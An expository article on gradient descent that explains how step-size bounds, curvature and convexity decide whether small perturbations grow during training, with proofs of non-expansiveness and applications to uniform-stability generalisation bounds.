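# Step-size bounds, the edge of stability and the growth of perturbations in gradient descent

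## Gradient descent, curvature and how a small change in the starting point is carried through training

Gradient descent is a method for finding a low point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In machine learning, the function is the *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data. Its inputs are the *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A small neural network has a few thousand parameters and a large one has billions. Training changes the parameters from an initial setting, usually a random one, to a final one.

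If every step uses the whole training set, gradient descent has no randomness after the start, so the initial parameters determine the final ones. Two runs that start very close together may end up closer together or further apart, depending on the size of the steps and the curvature of the loss along the way.

### The shape of the loss

Think of the full list of parameters as one point x, in a space with a dimension for each parameter, and write f(x) for the loss at that point. The gradient, ∇f(x), lists the slope of the loss in each dimension, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the other way:

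x → x − η∇f(x)

Practitioners usually call the step size, η (eta), the learning rate. With one parameter, the loss is a curve and the gradient is its slope. Where the curve rises to the right, the update moves x to the left, and a steeper slope gives a longer move.

Two runs that start at neighbouring points move closer together or further apart only because the slope differs between them. In one dimension, the second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes. It is positive in a valley, zero on a straight incline and negative on the crest of a hill. With many parameters, the equivalent is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A small move along an eigenvector changes the gradient only along that eigenvector, by λ per unit of distance, where the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction.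 *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) calls the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian the *sharpness*.

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives the standard definitions of two properties that limit a loss's curvature. A loss is *convex* if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines, which for a twice-differentiable loss means that its curvature is never negative in any direction. Both x² and straight lines are convex, but cos x is not, because it curves downward at its crests. A loss is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which means that every curvature lies between −L and L. For example, x² is 2-smooth. Neither x⁴ nor |x| is L-smooth on the whole line for any L, because the second derivative of x⁴, 12x², grows without limit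 and the slope of |x| jumps at zero. If a loss is both convex and L-smooth, every curvature lies between 0 and L.

### What one step does to a perturbation

Take two copies of the parameters, x and x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation. After one update the difference between them is

δ − η(∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)).

For small δ the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, so the new difference is approximately (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of δ, and it vanishes entirely when f is quadratic. If δ lies along an eigenvector with curvature λ, then Hδ is just λδ, and the step multiplies the perturbation by

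1 − ηλ.

On the wall of a valley, the copy further from the bottom is on steeper ground and takes a longer step towards it, so the gap shrinks. If the step is too long, the two copies overshoot and swap sides, and at ηλ = 2 they end up as far apart as before. On the crest of a hill, the copy further from the top is also on steeper ground, but its longer step takes it away from the top, so the gap grows. The table shows each case, with a worked example for η = 0.1, where the threshold 2/η is 20.

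| Curvature λ | Factor 1 − ηλ | Effect of one step | Size after ten steps from 1, at η = 0.1 and constant curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Above 1 | Grows, same sign | λ = −5: 57.7 |
| Zero | Exactly 1 | No change | λ = 0: 1 |
| Between 0 and 2/η | Between −1 and 1 | Shrinks; the sign flips each step if λ is above 1/η | λ = 5 or 15: 0.001 |
| Exactly 2/η | Exactly −1 | Same size, sign flips | λ = 20: 1 |
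| Above 2/η | Below −1 | Grows, sign flips each step | λ = 25: 57.7 |

Perturbations thus grow at both ends of the table. Reducing the step size η can stop the growth from high positive curvature, because it raises the threshold 2/η. It can't stop growth from negative curvature, where the growth factor exceeds 1 for every positive η. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that gradient descent on a quadratic with a negative eigenvalue diverges along the corresponding eigenvector at any step size. A guarantee against growth therefore needs a condition on the shape of the loss as well as on the step size.

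Most introductions derive the factor 1 − ηλ for the distance between a single run and the minimum, rather than the distance between two runs. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an essay in the online journal Distill, does this for a quadratic bowl and finds that gradient descent converges when 0 < ηλ < 2 for every eigenvalue λ. On a quadratic, both distances change by the same factor along each eigenvector, because a run that starts at the minimum stays there and can serve as the second run. On other losses, the two distances can change by different factors, since a run may pass through regions whose curvature bears little relation to the curvature at the minimum.

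A perturbation usually has components along several eigenvectors, and the step multiplies each component by its own factor. A matrix's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a symmetric matrix, this equals the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, a standard fact that *Flatland* (2026) records as a lemma. One step can therefore stretch a small perturbation by at most the largest |1 − ηλ| over all the curvatures at that point. Hardt and colleagues apply the same measure to points any distance apart, defining how expansive an update is by the largest ratio of the distance between two points after the update to the distance before it. An update is *non-expansive* if this ratio never exceeds one.

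### From one step to a whole run

Over a run of n steps the one-step matrices multiply. If H₀, H₁ and so on are the Hessians at the successive points the run visits, a small initial perturbation δ becomes approximately Jδ, with

J = (I − ηHₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀).

Belrose and Scherlis (2024) call J the *training Jacobian* in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th final parameter with respect to the j-th initial parameter. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) derive the same product in *The Butterfly Effect* for their experiments on perturbed training runs, and note that growth can come from either high positive curvature or negative curvature in the direction of the perturbation.

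On a quadratic loss the Hessian is the same everywhere, so J is a single one-step matrix raised to the power n, and it scales each eigenvector of the Hessian by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. On any other loss the eigenvectors may change direction during training, and one step may shrink a direction that the previous step stretched. The spectral norm of J can therefore be much smaller than the product of the one-step norms, but never larger.

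A product of symmetric matrices is generally not symmetric, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix no longer measure how much it stretches vectors. For example, the shear that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet it lengthens some vectors by a factor of about 1.6. The *singular values* measure this stretching. Belrose and Scherlis explain them with a small ball of starting points, which training carries to an ellipsoid. The singular values of J are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes divided by the radius of the ball, and the largest of them is the spectral norm.

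Cohen and colleagues use a two-dimensional quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 as a test. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and after ten steps a disc of starting points becomes an ellipse with half-axes 0.11 and 0.39 times the original radius. At η = 0.11 the threshold drops to about 18, below the larger curvature. The factors are then −1.2 and 0.89, and after ten steps the half-axes are 6.2 and 0.31 times the original radius.

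The *Lyapunov exponent* measures the average rate at which two nearby runs separate or converge over many steps. It is the average of the logarithm of the factor by which the distance between them changes at each step. A constant factor of 1.2 gives an exponent of about 0.18, and a factor of 0.89 gives about −0.12. If the exponent is positive, the runs separate exponentially for as long as the perturbation stays small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

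### Three uses of the word "stable"

Much of the literature calls a step size stable if it is below 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness. But the sharpness changes during training, and authors differ on where the bound must hold.

In the strictest sense, used by Cohen and colleagues, a step size η is stable if it is so small that the sharpness never rises to 2/η during the run. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) uses "stable regime" for steps smaller than 2 divided by the sharpness at the current point, and estimates how small a fixed step must be to stay in that regime throughout training. The critical value is about 2 divided by the highest sharpness along gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would trace from the same start. The Hessian at initialisation is not enough to determine this value, because the curvature may rise later.

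A weaker use of the curvature bound applies it only at the end of training. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a minimum is linearly stable if and only if its largest curvature is below 2/η, with perturbations along any flat directions multiplied by exactly 1 at each step. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) uses a nearly identical condition as a definition and studies all networks whose sharpness is at most 2/η. A theorem by Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025), in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium*, shows why this condition is natural. For almost every starting point and step size, if gradient descent converges at all, then every curvature at the limit is at most 2/η, though the theorem does not bound the curvature earlier in training.

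*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-parameter loss f(x, y) = e⁻ˣy² as a warm-up, and it shows how much can happen during training after a small change in the starting point. The loss forms a valley whose floor is the line y = 0 and whose walls become gentler as x increases. On the floor, the loss is zero and the curvature across the valley is 2e⁻ˣ. With step size η = 1, the curvature threshold is 2. A run that starts on the floor at x = −1 stays there because the gradient is zero. A second run starts beside it, at y = 0.1, where the curvature across the valley is about 5.4. The first step multiplies y by about −4.4, and over three steps y goes from 0.1 to −0.44, then to 1.9, then to −4.1. These swings also push x past 5, where the valley is almost flat. From there, y slowly returns to zero and the run settles near x = 9.4.

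The second run has ended at a minimum far flatter than the threshold, so by the weaker use its step size was stable. Yet the gap between the two runs has grown from 0.1 to more than 10. The loss does have some negative curvature away from the floor, but the first run never leaves the floor, where no curvature is negative, and the initial growth of a small perturbation to it comes from the step size alone. (The first run is also one of the exceptions that "almost every" leaves room for: it sits at a minimum too sharp for its step size, and any sideways nudge dislodges it.)

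In its loosest sense, "stable" means only that training does not diverge. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, summarise a 2020 result by Lewkowycz and colleagues on two-layer linear networks with squared-error loss. If the step size η is at most 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at initialisation, the network converges steadily. If η is above 4/λ, training diverges. In between, the loss first rises while the sharpness falls, then comes down again once the sharpness is below 2/η. Haas and colleagues call training stable if the loss, gradients and internal activations stay bounded as networks get wider, even if the raw outputs grow without limit. Two papers from 2026 describe the same behaviour in opposite terms. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes networks as crossing the bound "without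 instability", whereas Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, call the oscillations there "linearly unstable" but bounded. Both descriptions are correct, since a perturbation can grow at each step for a while without the loss diverging.

### The central claim

In its strictest use, the step-size bound gives a guarantee for gradient descent on a convex loss. If η is at most 2 divided by the sharpness at every point the run visits, the spectral norm of the training Jacobian is at most one. Belrose and Scherlis state this briefly, as a contrast to explain why training a small network magnifies some perturbations. The proof is short and uses the fact that a product of matrices that stretch no vector also stretches no vector. The Jacobian covers only very small perturbations. For two starts a finite distance apart, the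 curvature between the runs matters too, but the distance between them will not grow if the convex loss is L-smooth everywhere and η is at most 2/L.

The claim is about the parameters, and it does not follow from anything about the value of the loss. On an L-smooth loss each step satisfies the *descent lemma*, which Tarmoun and colleagues give in the form

f(new x) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

So the loss falls at every step when η is below 2/L, unless the gradient is already zero, and the lemma does not require convexity. The distance between two runs can still grow. For example, f(x) = cos x is 1-smooth and has a maximum at zero. With η = 1, if one run starts at 0.01 and another at −0.01, the loss falls at every step of both runs and converges to its minimum of −1. But one run converges to π and the other to −π, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to about 6.3.

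Conversely, a perturbation can persist in the parameters without affecting the loss. *Why Momentum Really Works* shows that, on a quadratic, each eigenvector contributes to the excess loss after k steps in proportion to λ(1 − ηλ)²ᵏ. A perturbation along a direction with λ = 0 therefore adds nothing to the loss at any step and keeps its original size throughout training.

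## Smooth convex losses: why no perturbation can grow below the step-size bound

Cohen and colleagues use a quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 as a test. The largest safe step size on it is 0.1, which is 2 divided by the larger curvature. Step sizes slightly below and slightly above 0.1 lead to very different results after fifty steps.

| Step size η | Factor per step, curvature 20 | Size after 50 steps, from 1 | Factor per step, curvature 1 | Size after 50 steps, from 1 |
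|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | −1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | about 9,100 | 0.89 | 0.003 |

The table shows that no perturbation can grow on a quadratic when the step size is below the bound. Two proofs, one using the Hessian and one using only the gradient, show that this also holds for other smooth convex losses. It isn't obvious there, because the Hessian's eigenvectors turn during training, and steps that are harmless individually might not be harmless in sequence.

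### A proof from the Hessian

Suppose the loss is convex and twice differentiable, and η is at most 2 divided by the sharpness at every point the run visits. Then every eigenvalue λ of every Hessian H along the run is at least 0 because the loss is convex, and at most 2/η because of the step-size bound. Every eigenvalue 1 − ηλ of the one-step matrix I − ηH therefore lies between −1 and 1. Because this matrix is symmetric, its spectral norm is at most 1.

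The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. For two matrices A and B and any vector v,

‖ABv‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖Bv‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖‖v‖,

and the same argument extends to any number of factors. The training Jacobian J is a product of one-step matrices, so

‖J‖ ≤ ‖I − ηHₙ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖I − ηH₁‖‖I − ηH₀‖ ≤ 1.

No factor can lengthen any vector, so their product can't either, even if the eigenvectors turn from one step to the next. This relies on the factors being symmetric, as the shear in the previous section shows.

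This covers infinitesimal perturbations. To extend it to larger ones, we apply the update to every point on the straight line between the two starting points. If no small piece of the line gets longer, the resulting curve is no longer than the line, and the straight distance between its ends is no longer than the curve. Bauschke and Combettes (2009), in *The Baillon-Haddad Theorem Revisited*, state more generally that a continuously differentiable map on an open convex region is non-expansive if and only if its derivative has norm at most 1 at every point. For a gradient step, this means that all curvatures in the region must lie between 0 and 2/η. The two conditions are therefore necessary as well as sufficient to ensure that a single step never moves any pair of points further apart.

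### A proof from the gradient alone

The second proof needs no Hessian. Let d be the difference between two points x and y, and let g be the difference between their gradients, ∇f(x) − ∇f(y). After one step the difference between the points is d − ηg, and its squared length is

‖d − ηg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2η⟨g, d⟩ + η²‖g‖²,

where ⟨g, d⟩ is the inner product. The middle term pulls the points together and the last term measures the overshoot. On a convex loss ⟨g, d⟩ is never negative, but that isn't enough, because the overshoot could still be larger than the pull. The proof needs the pull to be strong whenever the gradients differ a lot:

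⟨g, d⟩ ≥ (1/L)‖g‖².

A gradient with this property is *co-coercive*. Substituting the inequality into the expansion gives

‖d − ηg‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − η(2/L − η)‖g‖².

For any η up to 2/L, the subtracted term is zero or positive, so the distance can't grow. Hardt and colleagues prove their version of the lemma this way.

Baillon and Haddad showed in 1977 that the gradient of every convex L-smooth function is co-coercive. The result requires convexity. Bauschke and Combettes give the map x → −x as an example of a non-expansive map that is not co-coercive. It is the gradient of −‖x‖²/2, which is 1-smooth but has curvature −1 in every direction. If two points differ by d, their gradients differ by g = −d, so ⟨g, d⟩ = −‖d‖² and a gradient descent step moves the points apart.

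When the loss is convex and L-smooth everywhere, a short proof of co-coercivity follows from the descent lemma. Tilt the loss so that y becomes its lowest point, by defining

φ(z) = f(z) − ⟨∇f(y), z⟩.

The tilt leaves every curvature unchanged, so φ is still convex and L-smooth. Its gradient at y is zero, which makes y a minimum. Its gradient at x is g. A gradient step of size 1/L from x lowers φ by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), according to the descent lemma, and it can't take φ below its minimum φ(y). Hence φ(x) − φ(y) is at least ‖g‖²/(2L), or in terms of f,

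f(x) − f(y) − ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/(2L).

The same inequality holds with x and y exchanged. Adding the two cancels the loss values and leaves ⟨g, d⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/L.

The step in this argument might land far from both points, so the loss has to be convex and L-smooth everywhere. Some losses are smooth only in part of the space. For example, x⁴ is 12-smooth between −1 and 1. Wachsmuth and Wachsmuth (2022) show in *A simple proof of the Baillon–Haddad theorem* that co-coercivity holds on any open convex region where the loss is convex and L-smooth, again without using second derivatives. Two runs on x⁴ that stay between −1 and 1 therefore never move farther apart if η is at most 1/6.

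### What the second proof adds

The second proof, which uses gradients, covers perturbations of any size directly and also handles losses whose curvature jumps. The Huber loss, a common choice for regression with outliers, is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out. Its slope is continuous but its second derivative isn't, so the Hessian doesn't exist where the pieces join, but the gradient proof still applies there.

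The inequality also gives a minimum for how much closer the runs get at each step. On the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, at η = 0.09, the coefficient η(2/L − η) is 0.0009. For a perturbation of length 1 along the steeper direction, g has length 20, so the squared distance falls by at least 0.36, from 1 to 0.64. This is exactly the true fall, since the step multiplies the perturbation by −0.8. The inequality is tight for curvature L but loose for smaller curvatures. Along the flatter direction, it guarantees a fall of only 0.0009, whereas the true fall is about 0.17.

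The squared distance between the two runs starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so its total decrease is finite. When η is strictly below 2/L, the sum of ‖g‖² over all steps is therefore finite too. This means that g, the difference between the two runs' gradients, tends to zero, although the runs themselves may stay apart forever. If the loss has a minimum, a run that starts there stays there with zero gradient, and comparing any other run with it shows that the other run's gradient also tends to zero.

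Wachsmuth and Wachsmuth note that co-coercivity is equivalent to the gradient step with η = 2/L being non-expansive, which explains why 2/L is the natural limit. Any shorter step is a weighted average of staying put and taking the 2/L step, and a weighted average of two non-expansive maps is non-expansive.

These results hold for Euclidean distance, but the difference in an individual parameter can still grow. Take the loss (a + b + c)²/2, whose largest curvature is 3, and let η be 2/3. A perturbation of (1, −1, −1) becomes (5/3, −1/3, −1/3) after one step. Its Euclidean length stays √3, but the largest difference in any one parameter grows from 1 to 5/3. Wachsmuth and Wachsmuth likewise show that some standard equivalences for smooth convex functions fail when distance is measured by the largest coordinate instead of Euclidean length.

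### Flat directions and strong convexity

Below the step-size bound, perturbations cannot grow, but they need not shrink. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian for one training example with input vector u is uuᵀ, which has curvature in only one direction. With 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, at least 900 perpendicular directions are therefore flat. Every one-step matrix leaves perturbations in those directions unchanged, so the spectral norm of J is exactly 1 however long training lasts.

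A loss can also have positive curvature everywhere without the gap between two runs shrinking at a fixed rate. The logistic loss for a single example, log(1 + e⁻ˣ), flattens out as x grows, so each step closes a smaller fraction of the gap as the runs move right. After t steps the gap is roughly proportional to 1/t, rather than exponentially small. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore zero, even though the gap vanishes.

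*Strong convexity* excludes both cases. A loss is γ-strongly convex if subtracting (γ/2)‖x‖² leaves it convex, which for a twice-differentiable loss means that the curvature is at least γ everywhere. The largest one-step factor is then the larger of |1 − ηγ| and |1 − ηL|. For steps up to 2/(L + γ), the larger is |1 − ηγ|, and every step shrinks every perturbation to at most 1 − ηγ of its size. Hardt and colleagues prove the slightly weaker factor 1 − ηLγ/(L + γ) from co-coercivity, without using second derivatives.

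The quadratic in the table has L = 20 and γ = 1, so the best step size for shrinking perturbations is 2/21, or about 0.095. At that step size, the factor is −0.905 in the steep direction and 0.905 in the shallow one. Longer steps can still satisfy the bound, but perturbations in the steep direction shrink more slowly. At η = 0.099, the factor in that direction is −0.98.

Weight decay adds (γ/2)‖x‖² to the loss, which raises every curvature by γ and makes any convex loss strongly convex. With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies a perturbation along a formerly flat direction by 0.999, so it shrinks to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to 0.005% after 10,000. The largest safe step size falls only slightly, from 2/L to 2/(L + γ).

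Over a whole run, the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary to prevent a small perturbation from growing. In one dimension, a step with ηλ = 2.5 multiplies the perturbation by −1.5, but if the next step has ηλ = 0.5, the perturbation ends at 0.75 of its original size. The same next step could also offset a step through negative curvature that multiplies the perturbation by 1.5. When a condition fails, whether a perturbation grows over the run depends on the other steps and on the perturbation's direction.

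### Minibatches, projections and rounding

Large models are usually trained with *stochastic gradient descent*, in which each step uses the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. The proofs still hold if the step size satisfies the bound for the loss on each batch, because a chain of different non-expansive maps is non-expansive.

If every example's loss is convex and L-smooth with L at most 2/η, then so is the average over any batch, and the guarantee holds for all batch sizes. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) use this observation in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* to treat full-batch and minibatch training with one argument. Bounding only the curvature of the full-batch loss is not enough for minibatch training. Suppose two training examples have losses 19x² and x², with curvatures 38 and 2, so the average loss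 has curvature 20. At η = 0.09, full-batch gradient descent multiplies a perturbation by −0.8 at each step. Steps that alternate between the two examples multiply it by −2.42 and 0.82 in turn, so it almost doubles in size every two steps.

The two runs must also use the same batches in the same order. Otherwise they apply different maps and can separate even if they start at the same point. For example, with the losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2 and a step size of 0.1, two runs that start at zero but draw different examples are at 0.1 and −0.1 after one step.

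Perturbations also cannot grow if the step size varies over time, as long as each step meets the bound. The same is true if the parameters are projected back onto a convex set after each step, for instance to keep their length below a limit, because such projections are non-expansive too. The argument does not directly apply to momentum, because its update depends on previous steps as well as on the current point.

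Rounding can also break the guarantee. Computers store parameters with limited precision, and Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study gradient descent on a grid of evenly spaced values, with each update rounded to the grid. A small example shows how rounding can push two points apart. Let the loss be 0.15a² + 0.2ab + 0.15b² + 0.4b, with curvatures 0.5 and 0.1, let the grid be the whole numbers, and let η = 1, well below the bound of 4. From (0, 0) the update is (0, −0.4), which rounds to (0, 0), so the point does not move. From (1, 0) the update is (−0.3, −0.6), which rounds to (0, −1), so the point moves to (1, −1). The distance between the points grows from 1 to √2, whereas exact arithmetic would have reduced it to about 0.73.

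### Convex losses with a kink

The absolute value |x| is convex, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Suppose two runs start at 0.001 and −0.001 with η = 0.1. One step takes the first to −0.099 and the second to 0.099, so the gap between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198, a factor of 99.

This growth does not show up in the Hessian. The second derivative is zero on both sides of zero, so the derivative of each update is exactly 1, and so is the training Jacobian of either run. The growth comes entirely from the kink between the two points, which an infinitesimal perturbation never crosses.

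No step size prevents this. For any η, two runs that start at ±ε, with ε much smaller than η, are almost 2η apart after one step, so the factor by which their distance grows has no upper limit as ε shrinks. Smoothing the kink helps. If a parabola replaces the tip of |x| between −0.05 and 0.05, meeting the straight parts with matching slopes, the curvature there is 20 and the threshold for η is 0.1. At η = 0.1, the same two runs swap places at each step and stay 0.002 apart. A sharper tip would need a smaller step because its curvature is higher.

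Although the growth factor is unlimited, the growth itself isn't. Suppose that the slope of the loss never exceeds G, which is the condition that the loss is *G-Lipschitz*. Then g has length at most 2G. Convexity still makes ⟨g, d⟩ at least zero, so the expansion of the squared distance gives

‖d − ηg‖² ≤ ‖d‖² + 4G²η².

This inequality is the core of the analysis in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020). For the two runs on |x|, the squared distance rises by 0.0392, just under the bound of 0.04. Over T steps the squared distance rises by at most 4G²η²T, so the distance rises by at most 2Gη√T. Convexity therefore prevents exponential growth even without smoothness.

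On |x| the growth doesn't accumulate, because the next step takes the runs back to 0.001 and −0.001, but in many dimensions it can. Bassily and colleagues construct a loss, the maximum of many linear functions plus a slight slope, on which each step moves a run at right angles to its displacement so far. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances add, so the total distance grows like η√T. The construction needs at least as many dimensions as the smaller of T and 1/η².

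### Replacing one training example

Learning theorists wanted the non-expansive lemma for a different kind of perturbation, a change to one of the n training examples. How much the trained model changes as a result controls how well it does on new data.

The formal notion is *uniform stability*, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002. It compares two models trained on datasets that differ in a single example. The training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of datasets and every test example, the expected difference between the models' losses is at most ε, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. The algorithm's expected *generalisation error*, the gap between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data, is then also at most ε.

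Uniform stability bounds the generalisation error because a training example and a new example come from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves all averages unchanged. The average loss on a new example therefore equals the average loss on a training example when the model is trained with another example in its place. This makes the generalisation error the average effect of one such replacement on the loss. Uniform stability limits the effect of every replacement, so it also limits the average.

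Hardt and colleagues bound ε for stochastic gradient descent by following two runs step by step. The runs start at the same point and draw examples in the same random order, but their datasets differ in one example. Assume that every example's loss is convex, L-smooth and G-Lipschitz, and that η is at most 2/L. At each step, the runs draw either an example that both datasets share or the one that differs.

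- With probability 1 − 1/n the runs draw an example that the datasets share. Both apply the same non-expansive update, so the distance between them doesn't grow.
- With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs. Each run moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG.

The expected distance thus grows by at most 2ηG/n per step, and after T steps it is at most 2ηGT/n. Since the loss changes by at most G times the distance moved,

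ε ≤ 2ηG²T/n.

With 50,000 examples, G = 1 and η = 0.01, this allows a distance of 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. Full-batch gradient descent satisfies the same bound. The differing example affects every step, but with a weight of 1/n, so no step can add more than 2ηG/n to the distance.

The lemma guarantees that old differences don't grow while new ones arrive. Without it, a small difference from an early step could multiply through all the later ones. In *continual learning*, for example, a model trains on one task after another. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much replacing an example in an early task can change the final model. For convex losses and a constant step size of at most 2/L, the bound is the same at the end of the last task as at the end of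 that early task, however many tasks lie between. For non-convex losses with step sizes that restart at each task, the bound rises with the number of later tasks until it reaches a fixed cap.

### How tight the bound is

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, prove that the growth in proportion to T/n can really happen on smooth convex losses. Their examples are built from quadratics on which the expected distance between the runs follows a simple rule:

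new distance = (1 − ηλ) × old distance + ηs/n,

where s is the size of the difference between the two versions of the replaced example, and λ is the curvature in the direction of that difference. If λ is zero, nothing removes the old differences and the distance grows by the same amount at every step. If λ is positive, each step shrinks what has accumulated, and the distance levels off at s/(λn). If λ is negative, the distance grows exponentially.

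Strong convexity gives a much better bound. Hardt and colleagues show that on γ-strongly convex losses, with η at most 1/L, the distance is at most 2G/(γn) and ε is at most 2G²/(γn), no matter how long training lasts. With 50,000 examples, G = 1 and γ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.004. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dependence on 1/n can't be improved here either.

For non-smooth convex losses, Bassily and colleagues combine the growth from kinks with the effect of the replaced example. For full-batch gradient descent the distance is at most

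4G(η√T + ηT/n),

and in high dimensions no better bound is possible, apart from the constant. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, which has a practical cost. For a single pass with the usual step size, proportional to 1/√n, η√T is a constant and the bound says nothing useful about generalisation. Bassily and colleagues recover the best possible rate by taking much smaller steps and about n² of them, so a dataset of 1,000 examples calls for about a million steps.

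Rounding can do even more damage, for a different reason. Shin and Park give an example in which each data point is 0 or 1 and the loss is linear, so it has no curvature and can't magnify differences between runs. Suppose that an update based only on ones would move the parameter by exactly one grid unit. With 500 ones among 1,000 data points, the average update is half a unit and rounds to zero. With 501, it rounds to a full unit. The first run never moves while the second moves one unit at every step, so after T steps they are T units apart. In exact arithmetic they would separate by only a thousandth of a unit per step. A larger dataset doesn't prevent this, because changing a single data point can still break a tie between 500,000 ones and 500,000 zeros. Such ties are rare in random data, though, and Shin and Park show that for two-valued data like this the average generalisation error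 still falls in proportion to 1/√n.

### What is left without convexity

If the loss is L-smooth but not convex, the triangle inequality still gives a bound on a single step:

‖d − ηg‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + η‖g‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖d‖.

Hardt and colleagues use this factor for non-convex losses. A perturbation along a direction with curvature −L grows by exactly this factor at each step. With L = 20 and η = 0.01, a tenth of the largest safe step in the convex case, the factor is 1.2, so a perturbation can again grow to about 9,100 times its original size in fifty steps.

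Hardt and colleagues still get a useful bound by shrinking the step size over time, to at most c/t at step t. The factors 1 + cL/t then multiply to roughly T^(cL), which is polynomial growth instead of exponential. They also use the fact that stochastic gradient descent usually takes many steps before it first draws the replaced example. The two runs are identical until then, and the steps are already small by the time they differ. The resulting bound on ε grows like T^(cL/(1 + cL))/n. Zhang and colleagues later tightened this bound for a wide range of T, but also proved that exponential growth in T is unavoidable in the worst case with a constant step size.

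Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, point out that the shrinking steps may be so small that training needs exponentially many of them to get near a point where the gradient vanishes. They also give a one-layer network on which stochastic gradient descent is stable and full-batch gradient descent is not, although the two behave alike on convex losses. Full-batch descent uses the replaced example from the first step, so it has no initial period in which the runs coincide.

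The worst case also assumes that the curvature is as bad as L allows. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2018) replaces L in the exponent with a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting point, the loss there and the noise in the gradients. The resulting bound covers a single pass through the data and is smaller for runs that start in a flatter region with a lower loss.

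Hardt and colleagues measured the distance between parameters by training pairs of neural networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The tasks were image classification on three standard datasets and word prediction on a fourth. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory gave only an exponential bound. It grew faster when the differing example came at the start of training. The losses of these networks were not convex, so the lemma can't explain the slow growth. The factor 1 + ηL applies when the curvature along the perturbation is as negative as possible at every step, and the curvature in these runs was evidently much milder.

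## Convex losses trained with steps above the bound

Convexity keeps the factor 1 − ηλ from exceeding 1, but the factor can still fall below −1 when the step size is above 2/L. On a quadratic, gradient descent then diverges from almost every starting point. On other convex losses the curvature varies, so a run that overshoots may land somewhere flatter. It can then converge, settle into a cycle or wander chaotically.

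All of these happen in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. Each example has a feature vector x and a label y of 1 or −1. The model predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the parameter vector, and the loss is the average of log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) over the examples, with z = y(w·x). The curvature of log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is 1/4 at z = 0 and decays exponentially on both sides, so the Hessian is largest at w = 0. If no feature vector is longer than 1, L is at most 1/4 and every step size up to 8 satisfies the bound.

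### Separable data: large steps still converge

A dataset is *linearly separable* if some w classifies every example correctly. Scaling up such a w pushes the loss towards zero, so no finite w minimizes the loss, and w grows without bound during training. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent with any constant step size drives the loss to zero on separable data that meets a mild condition.

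They explain the idea with two examples, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), both labelled 1. Here the parameters are a and b, and the loss is the sum of the two examples' losses, not their average. Both examples pull a upwards, so a keeps growing, roughly like log(t)/γ after t steps. They pull b in opposite directions, and the overshooting happens in b. But the slope in b is never larger than 1, so with step size η, a step can't move b more than η past zero. Meanwhile, the growth of a flattens the loss in the b direction until the step size is no longer too large for the curvature.

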